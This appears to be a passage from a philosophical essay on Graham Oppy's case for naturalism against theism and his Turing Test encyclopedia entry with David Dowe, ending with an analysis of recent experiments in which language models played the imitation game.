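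Oppy had already explained his reasoning to Styles. If theists may say that God exists necessarily, naturalists may say the same of the first state of the universe. They then explain just as much about the beginning and assume less. As an answer to the charge of having no evidence, this is only comparative, since it gives no independent reason to think the first state was necessary. But the appeal to cosmologists is not decisive either. Physicists can describe universes with other initial conditions without contradiction, but atheists can also describe a godless universe without contradiction, and many theists still think one is impossible.

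### How many first causes?

In *How many and why?*, Gel (2021) accepts for the sake of argument that there is a first cause, then asks how many there are and why. Oppy's first state might consist of one thing, or 47, or 10⁸⁰. If the state is necessary, the number must be necessary too, but nothing about physical things seems to explain why there could not have been one more.

Gel thinks classical theists can explain the number. They believe that God is purely actual, meaning that God has no unrealised potential, and that God therefore has no parts. Gel argues that there could be only one such being. If there were two, one would need a feature that the other lacked. It would then consist of what the two had in common plus that feature, so it would have parts.

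A naturalist might say that future physics will settle the number. Gel replies that future science could just as well support theism, that physicists may be unable to tell whether a state was the first, and that even if they found the number, they probably could not explain why it had to be that number. He raises the same problem for the idea that many simple things sustain the world now, which Oppy seemed to suggest in a 2019 debate with the Catholic philosopher Edward Feser. Gel also offers versions of the argument for theists who do not believe that God is purely actual. For example, they could argue that there can be only one perfect being, because two would have to differ in some perfection.

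If Gel is right, step 2 of Oppy's argument is false. Theism would explain something that naturalism does not, so Oppy could no longer defend naturalism on simplicity alone. He would have to show that the gain in simplicity outweighs the lost explanation, and his criteria give no way to weigh the two.

Oppy does not seem to have answered Gel in print, but Joseph Schmid has defended him. Schmid points out that in the debate with Pearce, Oppy says there is one initial thing, the "initial singularity". So Oppy can say how many first causes there are, though not why there had to be only one. Schmid also objects to Gel's claim that two purely actual beings would have to differ in some feature, because it assumes the identity of indiscernibles, the disputed principle that no two things can have exactly the same features.

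Gel (2022), in *‘There can be only one’*, defends the principle. Without it, he says, you could not be confident that there is only one pencil on your desk, since two or three indiscernible pencils would look the same. He compares this with a prisoner who sees one pine tree and learns that her kidnapper tossed a coin to decide whether to hide others exactly behind it. She should not assume that there is only one tree. The comparison is weak because the coin toss makes hidden trees as likely as not, while admitting that indiscernible pencils are possible does not make them likely.

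Gel also has an argument that avoids the principle. If Socrates were identical to humanity itself, nobody else could be human. Classical theists hold that God is identical to God's own nature, so nothing else could be God. This is a better argument, but it works only for people who accept that claim about God, and many theists do not. Gel claims only that explaining the number of first causes, combined with other evidence, may help justify theism's extra complexity, and he admits that there is no simple way to compare the two.

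### Is naturalism really simpler?

Theists can also attack step 1. Gel points out that one is the smallest possible number of first causes. Schmid replies that we should compare whole theories, and he applies three measures of simplicity that Oppy uses in *Is There a God?*:

- *Ontological*: how many things, and kinds of things, a theory includes.
- *Ideological*: how many undefined terms it needs.
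- *Theoretical*: how many basic principles it has, and how complicated they are.

Schmid argues that on each measure, a theist needs everything Oppy needs and something more. Theists can't save on basic principles by deriving the facts about nature from God, because nothing in God's nature logically entails how the universe began, what its laws are or how chance events turn out. They have to add these facts separately.

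McNabb (2022), in *Ockham on the Side of the Angels*, argues that the result depends on the metaphysics one starts with. Scholastic philosophers, who follow medieval thinkers such as Aquinas, distinguish what a thing actually is from what it could become. They also think that things exist to different degrees and have their existence by participating in something more fundamental. McNabb argues that theism is the simpler worldview for someone who already accepts all this.

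Oppy would count much of this metaphysics as a further disadvantage. In the debate with Pearce, he objects to the scholastic view that words such as "good" apply to God only by analogy with their ordinary sense, because the special senses add to the theory's undefined terms. A naturalist who agrees with him has no reason to accept McNabb's conclusion. But a scholastic who has independent reasons to accept the metaphysics can reasonably reject step 1, just as other theists can reasonably reject step 2.

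## The Turing Test encyclopedia entry with David Dowe

Oppy and David Dowe co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, which is about Alan Turing's proposal for deciding whether machines can think. The two had attended the same university college. They have also defended a preference for simpler theories in statistics, and Oppy's case for naturalism relies on the same preference.

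### Dowe, message lengths and Tipler

Dowe took his doctorate in 1991 and was soon publishing with Chris Wallace, who developed Minimum Message Length (MML), a Bayesian method of inference. They and their colleagues applied it to subjects as different as protein structure and bereavement.

MML treats inference as a problem of sending a message. The sender first states a hypothesis, then states the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. An efficient code gives probable things short descriptions, so that something with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits (binary digits). The total length in bits is

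−log₂ P(hypothesis) − log₂ P(data, given the hypothesis)

and the best hypothesis is the one that makes this total shortest. If there is a fixed list of hypotheses, Bayes' theorem implies that this is also the most probable one given the data.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. Describing the data takes 100 bits if the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and about 72 if the hypothesis is that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Stating the figure of 80 per cent adds only a few bits, so the second hypothesis is better. If there were 55 heads, a hypothesis of 55 per cent would shorten the description of the data by less than one bit, which is less than stating the figure would add. A more complicated theory is preferable only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than its extra complexity takes to state.

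In "Bayes not Bust!" (2007), Dowe, Steve Gardner and Oppy used minimum message length (MML) to answer Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who had attacked Bayesian accounts of simplicity. Forster and Sober recommended Akaike's information criterion, which penalises a theory for each adjustable number. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy replied that this criterion does worse than MML on small samples and that, in some problems, it never settles on the truth however much data there is. They also argued that MML avoids a familiar problem for Bayesians, whose best estimate can change when they merely redescribe a quantity, for example by using a square's area instead of the length of its side.

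By then Dowe had long been connecting MML with the Turing Test. In *David Dowe*, his annotated list of publications, he traces the idea to around the time of a talk he gave in February 1996. In papers from 1997 and 1998, he and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed a computational extension to the test. They pointed out that compression can measure one part of intelligence, the ability to learn general patterns from examples. Someone who has worked out the rule behind a long sequence can describe the sequence briefly, while someone who has only memorised it has to write it all out. Two machines could give the same answers and still differ in this way, which is presumably why Dowe and Hájek called their extension "non-behavioural".

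Oppy came to the subject from the philosophy of mind, which he taught regularly in the years before the entry appeared, and partly from the philosophy of religion. In 1998 he published an article on Swinburne's distinction between the mental and the physical, and a critical notice of *The Physics of Immortality* by the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler predicts that intelligent life will spread through the universe and that powerful computers will eventually resurrect the dead by simulating them. His theory requires that computers can have minds, since otherwise the simulated dead would not be alive again. In the notice, *Tipler* (Internet Infidels), Oppy mentions a suspicion that the book is an elaborate joke, but assumes that Tipler is serious. He criticised the theory again in *Colonising the Galaxies*. Oppy and Dowe quote a calculation from Tipler's book in their entry.

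### The game and the two claims

Turing described the imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, knowing them only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Most commentators think this prediction was wrong. Oppy and Dowe point out that the test could still be good, because anyone running it can choose a different length or pass mark.

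They also distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The Turing Test Claim is that doing well in a sufficiently demanding imitation game is very good evidence of intelligence. The Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could do well in such a game. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. In the first version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003), Oppy and Dowe suggested that Descartes would have done so, since he thought that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it.

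Something intelligent could fail the test even if the Turing Test Claim is true. A machine that would not lie about being a machine would fail immediately, and an intelligent alien might not know how to chat like a human. Critics have called the test chauvinistic for this reason, but Turing needs to claim only that whatever does well is probably intelligent.

### How much evidence a game provides

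Oppy and Dowe think the most plausible version of the test is probabilistic. How much a machine's success should raise our confidence that it is intelligent depends on the amount of questioning, the skill of the interrogators and human contestants, and the number of games. Doing much better than chance in many long games against a variety of skilled opponents is strong evidence, but later losses could easily cancel the weak evidence from one short win against beginners. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might get through a game by luck, but playing enough games makes repeated success by luck as unlikely as one wishes.

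Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that the test can detect only complete success. In Turing's first version of the game, a man tries to pass for a woman. Hayes and Ford argued that a man who failed to seem feminine in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose. Oppy and Dowe reply that this depends on how many questions he answers. If each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of giving him away, his chance of at least one slip in *n* answers is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is about 41 per cent for five answers, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty, so he would usually survive a short game.

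They add that interrogators could give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, such as a 75 per cent chance that A is the machine. Dowe had been writing since the mid-1990s about football-tipping competitions that worked this way.

### Souls, look-up tables and the Chinese Room

Turing considered nine objections. According to the theological one, thinking requires an immaterial soul, which only God can provide. Oppy and Dowe note that there are serious objections to both immaterial souls and theism, but they mainly reply by granting both. If God can unite souls with human bodies, God could presumably unite them with computers, or even with rocks, and there is little evidence that God is "dead set against" giving souls to computers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks God rules out thinking machines, but it does not show whether a particular computer has a soul. A believer in souls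 might doubt that conversation is good evidence of one, although they have to rely on behaviour to judge other people too.

Ned Block attacks the Turing Test Claim. He imagines a creature, known as Blockhead, that looks human but runs on a huge look-up tree containing a ready-made response to every possible sequence of inputs. Blockhead could behave exactly as you would for your whole life, but Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Oppy and Dowe are not sure that Blockhead would have no intelligence, since it does process information. Their better reply is that the laws of physics rule Blockhead out, and a test that provides only probabilistic evidence does not have to deal with every creature we can imagine.

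They support this with Tipler's calculation about a person working through a test-passing program by hand. Tipler supposes that the program fills 100 million books and that the person must consult them all within 100 seconds, because we can recall anything in our memories in about that time. That leaves a millionth of a second per book. Moving each half-kilogram book a metre in that time would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ joules in total, as much as 300 million large nuclear power stations produce in 100 seconds. However, this calculation rules out only a person working at the speed of conversation. Drew McDermott's estimate, which Oppy and Dowe also cite, is more relevant to Blockhead. He calculates that a look-up table for fifty exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

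Oppy and Dowe admit that the argument has a gap, because even if nobody could build Blockhead, there may be some other physically possible way to simulate intelligence without having it. Language models do not work like Blockhead, so its impossibility does not settle whether they are intelligent.

John Searle's Chinese Room is another attempt to separate behaviour from understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering messages in Chinese, and people outside believe the replies come from a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that nothing in the room understands Chinese and that a computer does nothing relevantly different. He concludes that no computer thinks merely by running a program.

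Oppy and Dowe point out that this conclusion is compatible with the Turing Test Claim. If computers cannot think and the test is a good one, we should expect computers to fail it. Searle's argument counts against the test only if computers can pass, which seemed unlikely in 2003. But if language models can now pass a demanding version, we have to reject either Searle's argument or the Turing Test Claim. Oppy and Dowe suggest two possible flaws in the argument. If we add sensors and let the room update its rules, it is much less clear that nothing there understands. And if the room works from a giant look-up table, real computers may differ from it in an important way.

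### Proudfoot's reading of Turing

Oppy and Dowe mostly treat the interrogator's verdict as evidence of something the machine has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argues instead that Turing's concept of intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it in suitable conditions. Some philosophers hold a similar view of colour, on which for a thing to be red is for it to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's reading, the rules of the game matter even more, because they help determine which responses count. Oppy and Dowe mention this dispute in a single sentence and cite Michael Wheeler for the opposing view.

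### From 2003 to GPT-3

The first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is dated 9 April 2003, and the latest revision is from 2021. The newest works in the revision's bibliography are from 2020. Oppy and Dowe have cut a long quotation from Descartes and added more recent literature, but they have kept much of the original wording, including the reply to the theological objection.

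They also kept their remarks on the fear that thinking machines might dominate, enslave or exterminate us. They observe that this fear could be a reason not to build them, but is no reason to believe that machines cannot think. They decline to assess whether the fear is justified, which they say would be "a major task".

In the 2003 version of the entry, Oppy and Dowe's main example of the state of the art was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest whose programs were easy to detect. The current version also covers Eugene Goostman, a program that fooled 33 per cent of judges in 2014 and supposedly passed the test. Oppy and Dowe reply that PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991, and that all these trials were too small to show how a program would do against an average interrogator.

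The most important addition concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Oppy and Dowe write that it is "not close to passing the Turing Test", because it neither perceives nor acts, and whether it understands anything is highly contentious. They leave open whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 might lead to something that passes, once someone connects it to senses and a means of acting.

These reasons are odd. The players only exchange text, so a machine does not need eyes or limbs to take part. And the test is supposed to help us find out whether a machine understands, so we cannot use doubts about its understanding to show that it would fail. Perhaps Oppy and Dowe meant that a program without senses could not hold a convincing conversation, since they say elsewhere that a plausible conversationalist has to keep up with events in the world. Researchers can check that prediction.

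### Language models in the imitation game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments from a 2025 preprint and add a longer one. In the original experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service, took turns as interrogators and human contestants. The interrogator held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which contestant was human.

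Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With this persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than the real people it was compared with. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56 per cent of the time. Without the persona, the two models scored 36 and 38 per cent respectively. GPT-4o, also without the persona, scored 21 per cent, slightly below the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

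Turing's prediction was modest. Interrogators identified ELIZA correctly 77 per cent of the time, not far above his figure of 70 per cent, so Oppy and Dowe were right not to treat that figure as the pass mark.

The five-minute conversations had a median of only eight messages, or about four answers from each contestant, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each. Conversations in these games had a median of 22 messages, or about eleven answers. A contestant with a one-in-ten chance of slipping in each answer would slip at least once in 34 per cent of the shorter conversations and 69 per cent of the longer ones. But interrogators identified GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, in only 41 per cent of the longer games.

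Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Proudfoot, got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They argue that nobody had properly followed Turing's instructions, which set no time limit and asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often with a machine as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. So they ran 37 games of each kind with no time limit. Interrogators identified the woman in 16 of the man-woman games, no better than guessing, but identified the machine in 36 of the human-machine games.

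It is doubtful that time limits explain the earlier successes, though Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may. They found that game length had no significant effect on accuracy, and their games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games in which GPT-5 did well. The choice of model and its instructions probably matter more. They told GPT-4-Turbo to write in formal language, while Jones and Bergen asked for slang.

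In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish because models have less Finnish text to learn from. They asked the model to write its own instructions for posing as a human. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in only two.

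| Trial | Machine | Games | Length | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 37 | No limit (average 14 minutes) | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 36 | No limit (30 to 100 minutes) | 47% |

The Finnish result is the least secure of the successes. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who gave a definite verdict could be anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds. The games were long, but judges asked only about five questions each. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.

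By Oppy and Dowe's criteria, Jones and Bergen's results are much better evidence than Eugene Goostman's, because they come from hundreds of games with several groups of people. They are weaker on the interrogators' skill, since the interrogators were laypeople and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried standard tricks for making a model ignore its instructions, so experts might well do better.

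It is unclear whether this kind of expertise should count. Oppy and Dowe want skilled interrogators, but in their reply to Hayes and Ford they also defend using ordinary judges, to exclude ways of spotting a machine that have nothing to do with intelligence. A trick that makes a model drop its persona may be one of these. If experts could win only by such tricks, their success would not show that the machine was unintelligent.

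The persona is a more serious problem because it doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model, so the score partly measures how well the persona disguises the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may really measure how humanlike a machine seems. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the results, because the models had to seem at least as human as the people they competed with. But those people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that the same instructions might have helped the people too. The models did have to make sense of whatever strangers chose to type, which is some evidence of intelligence on the Turing Test Claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how well an unintelligent system could do with the same persona, and ELIZA is not a fair comparison because it had no such persona.
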